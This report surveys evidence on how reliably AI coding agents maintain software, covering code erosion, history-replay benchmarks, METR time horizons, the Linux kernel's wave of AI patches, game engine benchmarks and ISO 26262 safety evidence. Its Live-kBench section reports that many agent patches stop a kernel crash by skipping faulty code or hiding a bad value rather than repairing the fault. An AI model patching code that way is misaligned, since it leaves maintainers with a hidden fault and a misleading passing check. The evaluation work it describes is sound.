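Erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77 percent of the paper's runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5 percent. The average number of functions with a CC of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function went from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its CC rose from 13 to 92. The agent started with Python's standard tool for reading command-line options but later replaced it with a hand-written loop that handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches.

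For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby programs to major frameworks.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The growth rates are the weakest part of this comparison. For the human projects, a step is the gap between two commits (saved sets of changes) that the researchers picked at random from the project's history. That gap may contain far more or far less work than a checkpoint. The agents' programs are also small and new, and one long function can dominate a small program, as in the toy example. The difference in verbosity is harder to dismiss, because only 18 of the 473 projects were above the agents' average.

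### Whether eroded code fails more often

Orlanski and colleagues found almost no relationship between erosion at one checkpoint and the pass rate at the next. The correlation was −0.018, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. If tangled code makes the next change harder, the correlation should be clearly negative. Erosion predicted the cost of the next checkpoint slightly better, with a correlation of 0.167. The program's length in lines was a better predictor of both, with correlations of −0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502 for cost.

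An experiment with prompts also found no link between cleaner code and better results. The researchers told three models to avoid very large functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and other common faults.

| Model | Strict rate, basic prompt (%) | Strict rate, quality prompt (%) | Erosion, basic prompt | Erosion, quality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2 | 11.2 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
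| GPT-5.4 | 10.7 | 9.2 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8 | 9.2 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

With the quality prompt, GPT-5.5's erosion was well below the average for human projects, but the model solved 11 fewer checkpoints. The paper lists only one run for each combination, which is too few to show that the prompt did harm, but there is also no sign that it prevented failures. Programs written with the prompt started out cleaner and then mostly deteriorated at about the same rate as those written without it, although GPT-5.4's code improved. A prompt that told the models to plan before coding had similar effects. The two prompts raised costs by 12.1 percent on average.

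Chen and colleagues also compared human and AI code on tasks that the models had solved. Fifteen of the 20 models scored better than the human programmers on an automated check of conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 scored worse on a maintainability index that accounts for branching. The models also changed fewer lines, so the human programmers may have used the extra lines to improve the code's structure. This comparison doesn't show that the models' code failed more often later.

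Eight checkpoints may be too few for the damage to appear. Agents may also cope with a 240-line function better than people do, since they can reread all of it in seconds. But people still have to review safety-critical code, so erosion matters even if it never causes an agent to fail. Present evidence supports using erosion to anticipate extra review effort more than to predict faults.

### Redoing the history of real projects

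SlopCodeBench covers only programs that agents started themselves. Other benchmarks have agents redo part of the history of established open-source projects. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives agents the notes for a project's next release and has them make the whole upgrade at once. *SWE-CHAIN* (2026) links such upgrades, so that each begins with the agent's own version of the previous release. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups commits into smaller goals called milestones, some of which depend on others. In SWE-CI, agents work towards a later version of a project over up to 20 rounds.

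| Benchmark | Tasks | Builds on the agent's own code? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-EVO | 48 upgrades in 7 Python projects | No | GPT-5.4 completed 25% |
| SWE-Milestone | 98 milestones in 7 projects, five languages | Yes | Best score 38.0%, against over 80% on separate tasks |
| SWE-CI | 100 stretches of history from 68 Python projects, 233 days long on average | Yes | Most models avoided all regressions in under 25% of tasks |
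| SWE-Chain | 155 upgrades in 12 chains from 9 Python packages | Yes | Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour |

SWE-EVO shows how much difficulty comes from the size of a change alone. GPT-5.2 completed 72.8 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but at most 22.9 percent of SWE-EVO's upgrades, which change an average of 610 lines in 21 files. In both benchmarks, a task counts as complete only if the code passes all its tests. The agent's earlier mistakes can't explain the drop, because every upgrade starts from the project's real code. The upgrades that no model completed combined about 15 pull requests on average, while the easiest combined fewer than two.

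The best score on SWE-EVO is in some doubt. Le and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's 25 percent as the highest, but their results table gives GLM-4.7 39.6 percent and GLM-5 37.5 percent in one of the two harnesses. Those scores would mean 19 and 18 completed upgrades, while the paper's analysis of difficulty implies that all the models together completed only about 17 distinct upgrades. Until someone resolves the contradiction, 25 percent is the safer figure.

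In SWE-Milestone, Deng and colleagues added the control that SlopCodeBench lacks by having agents start the same milestones either from the project's real code or from their own accumulated work. Agents scored above 80 percent on the separate tasks, but the best score in the continuous runs was 38.0 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2 to 21.1 percent. The projects are public, so models may have memorized some of the code, but that would help in both conditions and can't easily explain the gap.

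The score combines two quantities, one for new features and one for damage to old ones:

recall = (required tests fixed) / (required tests)

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a milestone requires 20 failing tests to pass, and the agent fixes 15 but breaks four that used to pass. Recall is 0.75, precision is 16/20, or 0.80, and the score is 0.77. If the agent breaks 60 tests instead, precision falls to 0.21 and the score to 0.33. An agent can easily break that many, because the average milestone has about 17 required tests and more than 6,000 tests of existing behaviour. One bad edit to a widely used function could break hundreds of them.

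In the continuous runs, agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but they introduced regressions faster than they repaired them. An unrepaired fault can lower the score of many later milestones, so the gap between 80 and 38 percent reflects how long faults last as well as how often agents create them. Very few milestones were completely right. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, 13.4 percent, and most successes came early in a run.

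*SWE-CHAIN* reports a milder decline partly because it doesn't count a test as a new regression if the test was already failing before the upgrade. Claude Opus 4.7 had a precision of 80.6 percent on this basis, and its code passed an average of 91.9 percent of the tests at the end of the chains. The benchmark also gives agents one chance to repair code that won't load or run properly, which raised average precision across all models from 54.0 to 65.4 percent.

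On the same benchmark, agents did much better with detailed requirements on one chain of upgrades to pytest. Claude Opus 4.7 had a precision of 7.8 percent when its instructions described only the problems to solve, and 88.1 percent when they also set out the expected behaviour and constraints. GPT-5.5 improved slightly more, from 9.5 to 92.1 percent. A single early fault can break a large share of a project's tests, so a few mistakes may explain the difference on this one chain. Even so, a team that gives agents vague requests should not expect to match the benchmark's main scores.

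SWE-CI puts the most weight on how a project fares later on. One agent, the "architect", studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. Another, the "programmer", carries them out, and the cycle repeats. After round i, the benchmark counts the passing tests, n, and compares them with the number at the start, n₀, and in the target version, n*:

aᵢ = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀, and (n − n₀) / n₀ otherwise

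EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

The value aᵢ is 1 when the agents reach the target and −1 when they have broken everything that used to work. A γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one pair of agents gets 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 in three rounds, and another gets 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Both average 0.5 with γ = 1, but with γ = 2 the declining pair scores 0.43 and the improving pair 0.63.

Chen and colleagues found that each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, with especially large gains among models released in 2026. But only two of the 20 models, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided regressions in more than half of the tasks. The setup makes regressions more likely than in normal use, because neither agent may run the tests. It also makes planning easier, because the architect can see which tests of the target version still fail, information that a team developing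 new software doesn't have.

### Success rates on longer tasks

Time horizons are another way to study how reliability changes with task length. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50 percent horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50 percent, not how long the model can keep working.

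The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for such curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his constant-hazard model, the agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task. Its success rate then halves whenever the task grows by a fixed length:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50 percent horizon. With h = 16 hours, the agent has about a 4 percent chance of failing in each hour of the task. It succeeds at least 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to 16 × log₂(1/0.8), or 5.2 hours. For 99 percent, the limit is about 14 minutes.

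METR's measurements of Claude Mythos Preview don't fit the constant-hazard model well. The 50 percent horizon was at least 16 hours, but the 80 percent horizon was only 3 hours 6 minutes, about 40 percent shorter than the model predicts. Based on the 80 percent horizon, the model would predict a 50 percent horizon of less than 10 hours. Mythos Preview failed more often on fairly short tasks than the model predicts, and less often on long ones.

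Differences between tasks could explain this. If half of the tasks had an h of 5 hours and the other half an h of 100 hours, the overall success rate would be 81 percent at 3 hours 6 minutes and 50 percent at 16 hours, close to both measurements. The agent would be fairly reliable at one kind of work and poor at another, even when the tasks took people equally long. A buyer would then need to know which kind of work the project contains, and couldn't learn that from the horizon alone.

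The misfit is not proof, however, because the 16-hour figure is at the limit of what METR can measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks are that long, so the estimate of the task length at which the success rate falls to 50% depends heavily on a handful of results and on the shape of the fitted curve.

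The choice of curve matters even more for high reliability. A logistic curve fitted through a 50 percent success rate on 16-hour tasks and 80 percent on tasks of 3 hours 6 minutes reaches 99 percent at about 4 minutes, while the constant-hazard model reaches it at 14 minutes. Both figures are extrapolations. To tell a 99 percent success rate from 97 percent, METR would need hundreds of short tasks with almost no faulty tests among them.

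### Repair and accumulated damage

The constant-hazard model assumes that every mistake is final and that each step is independent of the last. Neither assumption holds in real maintenance, and the two violations shift the results in opposite directions.

Checking and repair make long runs succeed more often than the model predicts. Suppose an agent makes 50 changes, and each has a 5 percent chance of introducing a fault. The chance of ending with no faults is 0.95⁵⁰, or 8 percent. If the agent's checks find four out of five faults and it repairs them before moving on, the chance that a change leaves a fault falls to 1 percent, and the chance of ending with none rises to 61 percent.

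Accumulated damage has the reverse effect. In SWE-Milestone, later milestones had lower scores, and faults inherited from earlier work accounted for a growing share of the failures. An agent that would almost certainly get two changes right in clean code may fail at both if an earlier change has broken something they rely on. Multiplying success rates from separate tasks would then make a long project look safer than it is.

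How often agents run tests seems to affect which of these effects is stronger. Deng and colleagues found the highest scores among agents that tested moderately often, and the lowest among those that kept editing the same files without testing them. GPT-5.2-Codex, which rarely ran tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ran them far more than the others, both scored relatively poorly. These are correlations across a small number of agents, so better models may simply have better testing habits.

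METR's tasks are separate, so a time horizon also can't be extrapolated to years of maintenance. A system that stays in service for 15 years will contain faults at almost any moment, and its condition depends on whether its maintainers remove them faster than new ones appear. In SWE-Milestone's continuous runs, even the strongest agents did not keep up with new faults.

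## Operating systems and game engines

Agents already struggle to keep ordinary programs free of regressions, and a fault in an operating system kernel is harder to find and can affect every program on the machine. The best evidence on how agents handle kernel code comes from Linux, because its developers work in public and received a very large number of AI-assisted changes in 2026.

### What a kernel demands

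Kernel code runs on several processors at once. One processor may free a piece of memory that another has just confirmed exists and is about to use. The machine may run for weeks before the timing causes a crash. *KGym* (2024), an early benchmark of kernel repair, therefore had to use tests that reveal a bug on some runs but not others.

Much of the Linux kernel consists of drivers, whose behaviour depends on the hardware they control. A virtual machine (a simulated computer) imitates only some of that hardware, and few developers own the rest. Many fixes also come without a test. *OSFoundry* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 eleven recent Linux fixes to redo, and a language model judges the result when a fix has no test.

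The kernel must also keep existing programs working. In version 6.19, developers improved the performance of restartable sequences, a feature that programs use for very short operations that must not be interrupted. The change was consistent with the documentation, but it broke TCMalloc, a Google memory-management library, which relied on behaviour that the documentation ruled out. The kernel's rule against regressions still obliged the developers to accommodate TCMalloc. Tux Machines' *LWN on Kernel Space* (2026) reproduces a report that cites this as an example of Hyrum's law, the principle that somebody will eventually depend on any observable behaviour of a system. A coding agent that followed the documentation could also have broken TCMalloc.

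Inside the kernel, developers are free to change the functions that drivers call, but someone then has to update the drivers. In *Keeping Up with the Kernel*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about 15,100 driver files in Linux 7.2, roughly eight times as many as a 2006 study found. About 5,300 of them use the same support library, so one change to that library can affect thousands of files. Such updates can take years. Developers added a new function for copying text in 2015, and 49 people had submitted 159 changes by the time the project removed the old function in version 6.8.

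### A bug that lasted four years

In 2016, a developer used Coccinelle to switch seven LED drivers to a newer function. Coccinelle is a tool that makes the same change wherever code matches a pattern. The function registers an LED with the kernel and ties the registration to a device, so the kernel cancels it automatically when the device is removed.

Four of the drivers tied the registration to a parent device instead of the LED's own device. If someone detached the LED's driver, the kernel freed the memory that described the LED, but the registration still pointed to that memory because the parent device was still present. Anything that then used the LED could read or overwrite memory that now belonged to something else. This use-after-free error can cause crashes and security holes.

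The drivers compiled, and the lights worked as long as nobody detached them. The fault stayed in Linux for more than four years, until a developer repaired all four drivers in 2020. To avoid it, the person making the change needed to know how long each device would exist, which the edited line doesn't show. The fault isn't evidence against AI, because a conventional tool introduced it. But a kernel benchmark that only compiles the code would have marked the faulty drivers as correct.

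### Stopping a crash without repairing the fault

Live-kBench tests agents on 534 Linux kernel crashes reported by Syzkaller, a tool that feeds the kernel unusual inputs until something breaks (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, 2026). The agent gets the source code, the crash report and a program that triggers the crash. It can also send its edits to a remote system, which takes about 20 minutes to build the changed kernel and try to crash it again.

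The final check tries to trigger each crash 25 times, because one run without a crash proves little. Of 5,340 patches by Gemini 3 Pro, 285 passed the first five tries but crashed in one of the next 20. Even 25 tries can miss a rare fault, since a kernel that crashes on one run in 20 has a 28 percent chance of completing all 25 without crashing.

The benchmark measures how often a patch stops the crash and how often it also matches the developer's fix in structure and logic. A language model compares the two fixes, and its judgments agreed with those of human reviewers on about 90 percent of 79 earlier patches.

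| Model | Stops the crash (%) | Also matches the developer's fix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.2 | 14.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.2 | 19.9 |

The share of sound repairs lies between the two columns. A patch can differ from the developer's and be just as good, but it can also stop the crash by skipping the faulty code or by replacing a bad value with a valid one, which hides the error. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share could be anywhere from 20 to 74 percent, too wide a range for a maintainer to rely on.

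Being able to test patches mostly helped agents stop the crash. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate of stopped crashes from 58.1 to 75.0 percent, but its rate of matching fixes only from 15.0 to 15.3 percent. When the researchers also told the agent which files the developer had changed, it stopped fewer crashes (69.4 percent) but matched more fixes (17.2 percent). More checking led to better programs on ProgramBench because the original program showed the right output, whereas a crash test shows only that one symptom has gone.

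Memorisation may explain some of the matches. Gemini 3 Pro matched 16.7 percent of the fixes that developers made before its training data ended and 13.6 percent of later ones. These models are all about a year old, so current ones may well do better.

### Noticing that a driver needs an update

CoEvoBench, a newer benchmark by Yang, Liu and colleagues, tests the kind of work that produced the LED bug. It consists of 316 driver updates that developers made between Linux 6.19 and 7.2. In 134 of them, the old driver no longer compiles with the new kernel. In the other 182, it still compiles, but developers had switched to a newer way of doing the same thing, as they had with the LED drivers. The typical update changes eight lines.

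The model receives the old driver and the new kernel with its documentation, but not the developer's change or similar changes to other drivers. A match in the following table means the model's code is identical or provably equivalent to the developer's.

| | DeepSeek Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old driver fails to compile: patch compiles (%) | 79.1 | 82.1 | 78.4 |
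| Old driver fails to compile: patch matches (%) | 41.0 | 32.8 | 41.0 |
| Old driver still compiles: patch compiles (%) | 30.8 | 76.9 | 23.6 |
| Old driver still compiles: patch matches (%) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Matching the developer's patch is a strict standard, so the researchers read every DeepSeek patch that compiled but differed from the developer's. If the patches they accepted are counted along with the identical ones, DeepSeek correctly updated 92 of the 134 drivers that had stopped compiling (69 percent), but only 16 of the 182 that still compiled (9 percent).

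On the 182 drivers that still compiled, DeepSeek usually failed because it did not detect that an update was needed, and it left 109 unchanged. It updated 16 correctly and introduced a defect into another 16. GPT-6.1 Sol changed far more of these drivers, but its patches matched no more often. Telling DeepSeek where the old functions appeared raised its matches from 6 to 19, so a developer who already knows what to change will get better results than one who relies on the model to find it.

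The table isn't a fair ranking because GPT-6.1 Sol ran at a low effort setting and Claude at a high one. The reviewers were the researchers, who don't maintain the drivers, and nobody ran the new drivers on real devices. The simple harness doesn't seem to explain the low scores. A version of DeepSeek that could edit files and run commands matched 43.3 percent of the updates to drivers that had stopped compiling and 1.6 percent of the other updates.

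### More fixes and more known vulnerabilities

Each Linux development cycle begins with a two-week merge window, when maintainers send new work to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. He then publishes weekly release candidates, which should contain mainly fixes. TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026) lists the number of commits in each merge window.

| Linux version | Commits in the merge window |
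|---|---|
| 7.0 | 12,468 |
| 7.1 | 13,963 |
| 7.2 | 14,395 |
| 7.3 | 16,267 |
| 7.4 | about 19,700 |

Torvalds attributes much of this growth to AI. In May he complained about trivial AI-driven fixes that arrived late in the cycle, each with a small chance of breaking something. He also said many people were reporting the same security bugs because they had used the same tools, as Kundu recounts in *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports*. By November he was much happier, because more of the work was arriving in the merge window, where developers have weeks to find mistakes. Larabel (2026) quotes his announcement at length in *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements, AMD Ryzen Zen 6 Preparations*.

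On 8 November, Torvalds wrote of the next release candidate that "much of this was driven by various AI fixes". He also relayed good news about BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small, automatically checked programs loaded by users. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026) reports that BPF saw more AI-written fixes than bug reports. But Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* and LinuxStans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* both give a weaker version, in which BPF's maintainer, Alexei Starovoitov, said that fixes of all kinds were arriving faster than new reports. That would mean BPF's backlog is shrinking, but it wouldn't show who or what wrote the fixes. Torvalds gave no figures and thought most other areas had not reached that point.

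AI also contributed less to that release candidate than its size suggests. Coccinelle, the tool behind the LED bug, accounted for most of the changed files, making one- and two-line edits to thousands of them.

An "AI fix" can mean that a tool found the bug, wrote the patch or did both. In August, TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026) described tools finding bugs and people fixing them. By November, according to It's FOSS's *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*, the tools were suggesting more of the patches, but people often rewrote them. The Linux record is therefore better evidence that AI can find bugs than that it can fix them unaided.

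Better searching also explains most of the rise in CVEs, the public identifiers for known security vulnerabilities. For much of the 6.x series, each Linux release fixed about 500. The number passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and 1,500 with 7.2, and Tom's Hardware expected it to exceed 2,000 with 7.3 if the trend continued. The figures come from a slide by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases. AI tools now search code that people rarely read, and many of the faults they find are minor and in obscure drivers. So the earlier counts were lower partly because people had searched so little, and the kernel has probably not become four times as dangerous.

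### The people who review the patches

Somebody has to read every patch, whoever wrote it, and this was a lot of work even before 2026. *Learning From Developers* (2026) counts 386,535 messages about memory management alone on the kernel's mailing list between 2015 and November 2025, almost 100 a day. When Darrick Wong gave up maintaining the XFS file system in 2023, he wrote that it had enough work for 20 full-time people but only about half that many to do it. In *XFS File-System Maintainer Stepping Down*, Larabel (2023) quotes him already complaining about AI-generated bug reports.

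The volume has since grown much faster than the number of reviewers. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, estimated that a third to a half of the 648 patches his team handled for version 7.3 were low-priority AI-driven work, and described the team as "completely overwhelmed". Networking has since gained another maintainer, but its developers increasingly postpone fixes to the next version, according to NewsBreak's *Amid All The AI Generated Patches & Bug Reports*.

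Kroah-Hartman responded by barring AI-generated patches from the staging area unless they fix a genuine security problem. The staging area holds drivers that don't yet meet the kernel's standards. He isn't opposed to AI in general and has used AI-assisted tools to find kernel bugs himself.

In November, Lorenzo Stoakes gave up reviewing several parts of the memory management code. He said of low-quality AI patches: "Nowadays it's pretty much half of what I see, if not more." Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* says he is keeping his other duties. The Russian outlet CNews (2026) reports in *Загадили все ядро* that he divided the reviewing among four people. Losing him as a reviewer does more damage than losing one programmer would, because a reviewer who knows how long each device exists could have caught the LED bug.

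A benchmark score doesn't include the work of reviewing patches. Suppose an agent submits 100 patches and 70 are good. It would score 70 percent, but a maintainer has to read all 100 to find the 30 bad ones, and may miss some.

Linux developers are also trying AI for code review. A system called Sashiko comments on new patches, and the networking team runs several leading models on each one to filter out invented problems. In March, Andrew Morton, who maintains memory management, proposed requiring contributors to answer Sashiko's comments, because it often found possible faults half a day after he had accepted a patch. Stoakes and others objected, according to an LWN report excerpted by Tux Machines in *LWN is Promoting LLM Slop* (2026). The dispute is partly about who does the work, since wrong comments also take time to answer.

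### Whether contributors must disclose AI help

Linux once required contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag to changes they had made with AI. In October, Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reported that the maintainers had decided to drop the requirement, but described the change as certain to go ahead, not yet complete. A month later, Tom's Hardware's report on Stoakes said the project's current position was that AI-assisted changes need no mark. Both accounts are second-hand, so contributors should check the kernel's own documentation and any stricter local rules, such as the one for staging.

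Nobody can reliably count the AI-written changes in Linux or compare how often they cause regressions, because there is no compulsory tag for them. The published estimates also measure different things. CNews estimates that AI generates up to a quarter of all proposed changes, Kicinski's estimate covers low-priority networking patches, and Stoakes described the bad patches that reached him. A company that wants to know how reliable agents' changes are in its own code should record which changes the agents wrote.

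### Small fixes and whole subsystems

Nearly all of this evidence concerns small changes. The developers' fixes in Live-kBench average 17 lines, and the typical update in CoEvoBench is about half as long. In an announcement quoted in Phoronix's *Linux 7.3-rc6 Released*, Torvalds described many of the AI-driven changes in version 7.3 as small repairs to error handling. Such repairs are valuable because error-handling code runs only when something has gone wrong, so ordinary use rarely tests it. But an agent can see from the existing code what the repair should achieve.

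Someone who designs a subsystem has to decide what thousands of drivers and programs will depend on, perhaps for decades. One subsystem that has been replaced is Binder, the mechanism Android apps use to communicate with one another. Google wrote a new version in the programming language Rust, and Linux included it alongside the old one from version 6.18 until developers removed the old version's 11,470 lines of C in version 7.4. Apps did not have to change, and Kroah-Hartman expects the new version to run on a few billion devices.

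None of the reports on AI in Linux describes an agent doing comparable work. The closest case is from another operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers received an AI-generated implementation of the Linux file system ext4 and were wary of it. But ext4 already existed, so the agent had a finished design to follow, as did the agents that wrote the C compiler. The Linux reports support using agents to find faults and draft short repairs, but they don't show whether agents can design a subsystem that others can build on.

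### What a game engine demands

A game engine has to produce every image, or frame, on time. At 60 frames a second, it has 1,000/60 = 16.7 milliseconds to read the controls, move the objects, detect collisions and draw the scene. If 99 frames take 10 milliseconds each and one takes 100, the average is 10.9 milliseconds, well under the limit, but the player sees the picture freeze for a tenth of a second. A hidden test that checks only the program's output wouldn't detect the freeze.

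Some faults in a game are visible only on the screen. For example, the game's data may record a door as open while the player sees it closed. A person, or a model that can interpret images, has to play the game or watch a recording to find such a fault.

Studios build games, editing tools and plug-ins on top of an engine, so Hyrum's law applies here too. Suppose an engine developer makes the collision calculation more accurate. A character might no longer reach a ledge in a finished game whose designers tuned every jump with the old calculation. The engine's own tests could all still pass, because its developers have never seen that game.

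### Benchmarks of making games

Several 2026 benchmarks have agents work with real engines. *GameDevBench* (2026) uses Godot, an open-source engine, partly because a Godot project consists largely of text that an agent can edit directly. Much of the work in other engines involves visual tools. In Unreal Engine, for example, designers can program by connecting boxes in a diagram called a Blueprint.

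Whether an Unreal task requires C++ or a Blueprint has a large effect on scores. *CraftBench-UE* (Wu, Calderone and Tsen, 2026) has ten pairs of tasks, each with a C++ version and a Blueprint version of the same gameplay, checked by the same tests. Across seven models, the completion rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for C++ than for Blueprints with one set of editing tools and 42.9 points higher with another. Of the Blueprints that agents finished on time and that passed the file checks, 42.2 and 50.0 percent failed when the tests ran the game. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the gaps are large, and a studio whose designers work mainly in Blueprints should not rely on a C++ score.

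Online games add another difficulty because every player's computer has to show the same events. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 110 C++ tasks from nine Unreal projects. The paper reports that compilation and superficial checks overestimate how often agents get the behaviour right in a full session.

Agents do worse when they have to make a complete game. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026) has them build games in Godot and replays recorded input to test whether the games work. It reports that agents can often produce fragments of a game but struggle to turn a specification into something playable. *From Code to Playable Systems* (2026) gives agents the same specifications in several engines and plays the results with real input. Only 16 percent of runs produced a game that reached its ending. Engineers using coding agents built versions that scored close to the maximum,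 so the tasks were feasible, and human guidance seems to have made much of the difference.

The choice of engine also changed which agents did best. Kendall's tau, another form of rank correlation, ranged from 0.14 to 0.62 between pairs of engines. With no ties, a tau of 0.14 means that only 57 percent of agent pairs were ranked in the same order on both engines, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A ranking from one engine is therefore weak evidence of how the agents would rank on another, even for the same game.

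### Maintaining the engine itself

All five benchmarks measure how well agents make or change games, and none has them change the engine. Even GameEngineBench takes its tasks from projects that use Unreal Engine rather than from Unreal's own source code.

| Benchmark | Engine | What the agent works on |
|---|---|---|
| GameDevBench | Godot | Existing game projects |
| GameCraft-Bench | Godot | A complete game |
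| CraftBench-UE | Unreal | Gameplay features |
| GameEngineBench | Unreal | C++ code in existing projects |
| CEGame-Bench, from *From Code to Playable Systems* | Several | A complete game |

Game developers can see all of their own game and play it after each change, but engine developers have to keep games they don't know working on hardware they may not own. A slowdown of two milliseconds could push some of those games over their frame budget. In this respect, engine developers are more like the Linux developers whose change broke TCMalloc. CoEvoBench may therefore be a better guide to engine maintenance than any of the game benchmarks, although it has no frame budget or visual output.

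For a more direct test, researchers could ask an agent to reimplement past changes to the Godot engine. They would run a collection of existing games before and after each change and compare the images, the slowest frames and any errors. Some of the games would have to be hidden from the agent, since the faults that matter most to studios appear in games the engine's developers have never played.

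## Vehicle software and the evidence that safety standards require

A Linux maintainer can merge a patch after reading it and seeing it pass some tests. A company that sells braking software also needs written evidence that the software is safe enough. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, sets out what that evidence should contain.

An automatic emergency braking system uses a camera and radar to detect when a collision is close, and brakes if the driver hasn't reacted. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a software fault that triggers the brakes. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though every part works as designed, such as when a metal bridge looks like a stopped car on radar.

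### From hazards to an integrity level

Before anyone writes code, engineers list the ways the function could hurt people. The car may hit a pedestrian if it fails to brake, or be hit from behind if it brakes hard for no reason. ISO 21448 uses unintended braking as an example, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the resulting rear-end collisions are neither harmless nor generally controllable.

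The engineers then rate each hazardous situation in three ways. Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly people could be hurt, exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the situation occurs, and controllability (C0 to C3) is how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm. A lookup table converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. If none of the ratings is zero, the table gives the same result as adding them up:

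S + E + C = 7, 8, 9 or 10 gives ASIL A, B, C or D

ASIL D is the strictest. A total of 6 or less gives QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality procedures are enough.

Suppose engineers rate sudden full braking on a motorway, with a lorry close behind, as S3, E3 and C3. The total is 9, so the goal of preventing it gets ASIL C. If they decide that most lorry drivers could stop in time, controllability becomes C2 and the rating falls to ASIL B. The rating therefore depends on a judgement about traffic and human reactions, which no test of programming skill covers.

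Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this judgement directly in *SAFARI*. They collected 3,000 cases of unintended acceleration from industrial safety projects and asked nine models to rate 1,000 of them. The main measure was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every grade equal weight, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common grade. GPT-5.5 had the best score for the ASIL, at 0.261. A few simple hand-written rules scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

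The most accurate combination got 53.3 percent of the ASILs right. Two engineers who reviewed the reference answers agreed on about 90 percent of them, although reviewing an existing answer is easier than producing one. The models' mistakes could be dangerous. When the true grade was A, B or C, the models chose QM in 14.9 percent of cases, and in 41.0 percent when prompted to write out their reasoning first.

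Models are better at listing hazards than at rating them. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 named 13 possible losses from emergency braking, including whiplash and rear-end collisions after inappropriate braking. SAFARI's models usually identified the people at risk. An engineer could reasonably use a model to check for forgotten hazards, but should not rely on it to assign the grade that determines how much evidence the rest of the project needs.

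### From a safety goal to a safety case

Engineers then turn each safety goal into testable requirements. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a template in which the system must avoid unnecessary braking above a comfortable level in a stated scenario, followed by the ASIL. A software requirement derived from it might let the program request full braking only if the camera and radar have both detected the same obstacle for 100 milliseconds.

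Traceability means that engineers can follow links from each safety goal to its requirements, the code that implements them and the tests that check them, and back again. If a supplier changes the camera software, engineers can use the links to find which braking tests to repeat. They can also find code that meets no requirement and requirements that no test checks. In a vehicle project, the SWE-bench Verified tests that check for behaviour missing from the task description would count as traceability faults.

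In the design, engineers have to set time and memory limits for every part of the program and show that a fault in a less critical part can't disturb the brakes. They then run unit tests on single functions and integration tests on the combined parts, eventually on the car's own control unit. They also introduce faults on purpose, for example by cutting off the camera signal. The safety case is the written argument that this evidence shows the function is acceptably safe.

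| Step | Evidence | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Rated hazards, ASILs and safety goals | SAFARI, for unintended acceleration only |
| Requirements | Testable requirements linked to safety goals | None of the coding benchmarks covered so far |
| Design | Structure, time and memory limits, protection from other parts' faults | SlopCodeBench measures the tidiness of the code, but not these limits |
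| Code | Source code that follows set rules, with reasons for exceptions | FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench grade quality by general standards |
| Unit tests | Tests based on requirements, and a measure of how much code they exercise | Most benchmarks supply the tests and don't grade the agent's own |
| Integration tests | Results on the real hardware, including with faults | Whole-program benchmarks run on ordinary computers |
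| Safety case | An argument that connects all of the above | None of the coding benchmarks covered so far |

The ASIL determines how thorough the work has to be at most of these steps. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes how ISO 26262 recommends or requires particular methods depending on the level. A coding benchmark has no equivalent, since a wrong answer lowers the score by the same amount whether it affects the radio or the brakes.

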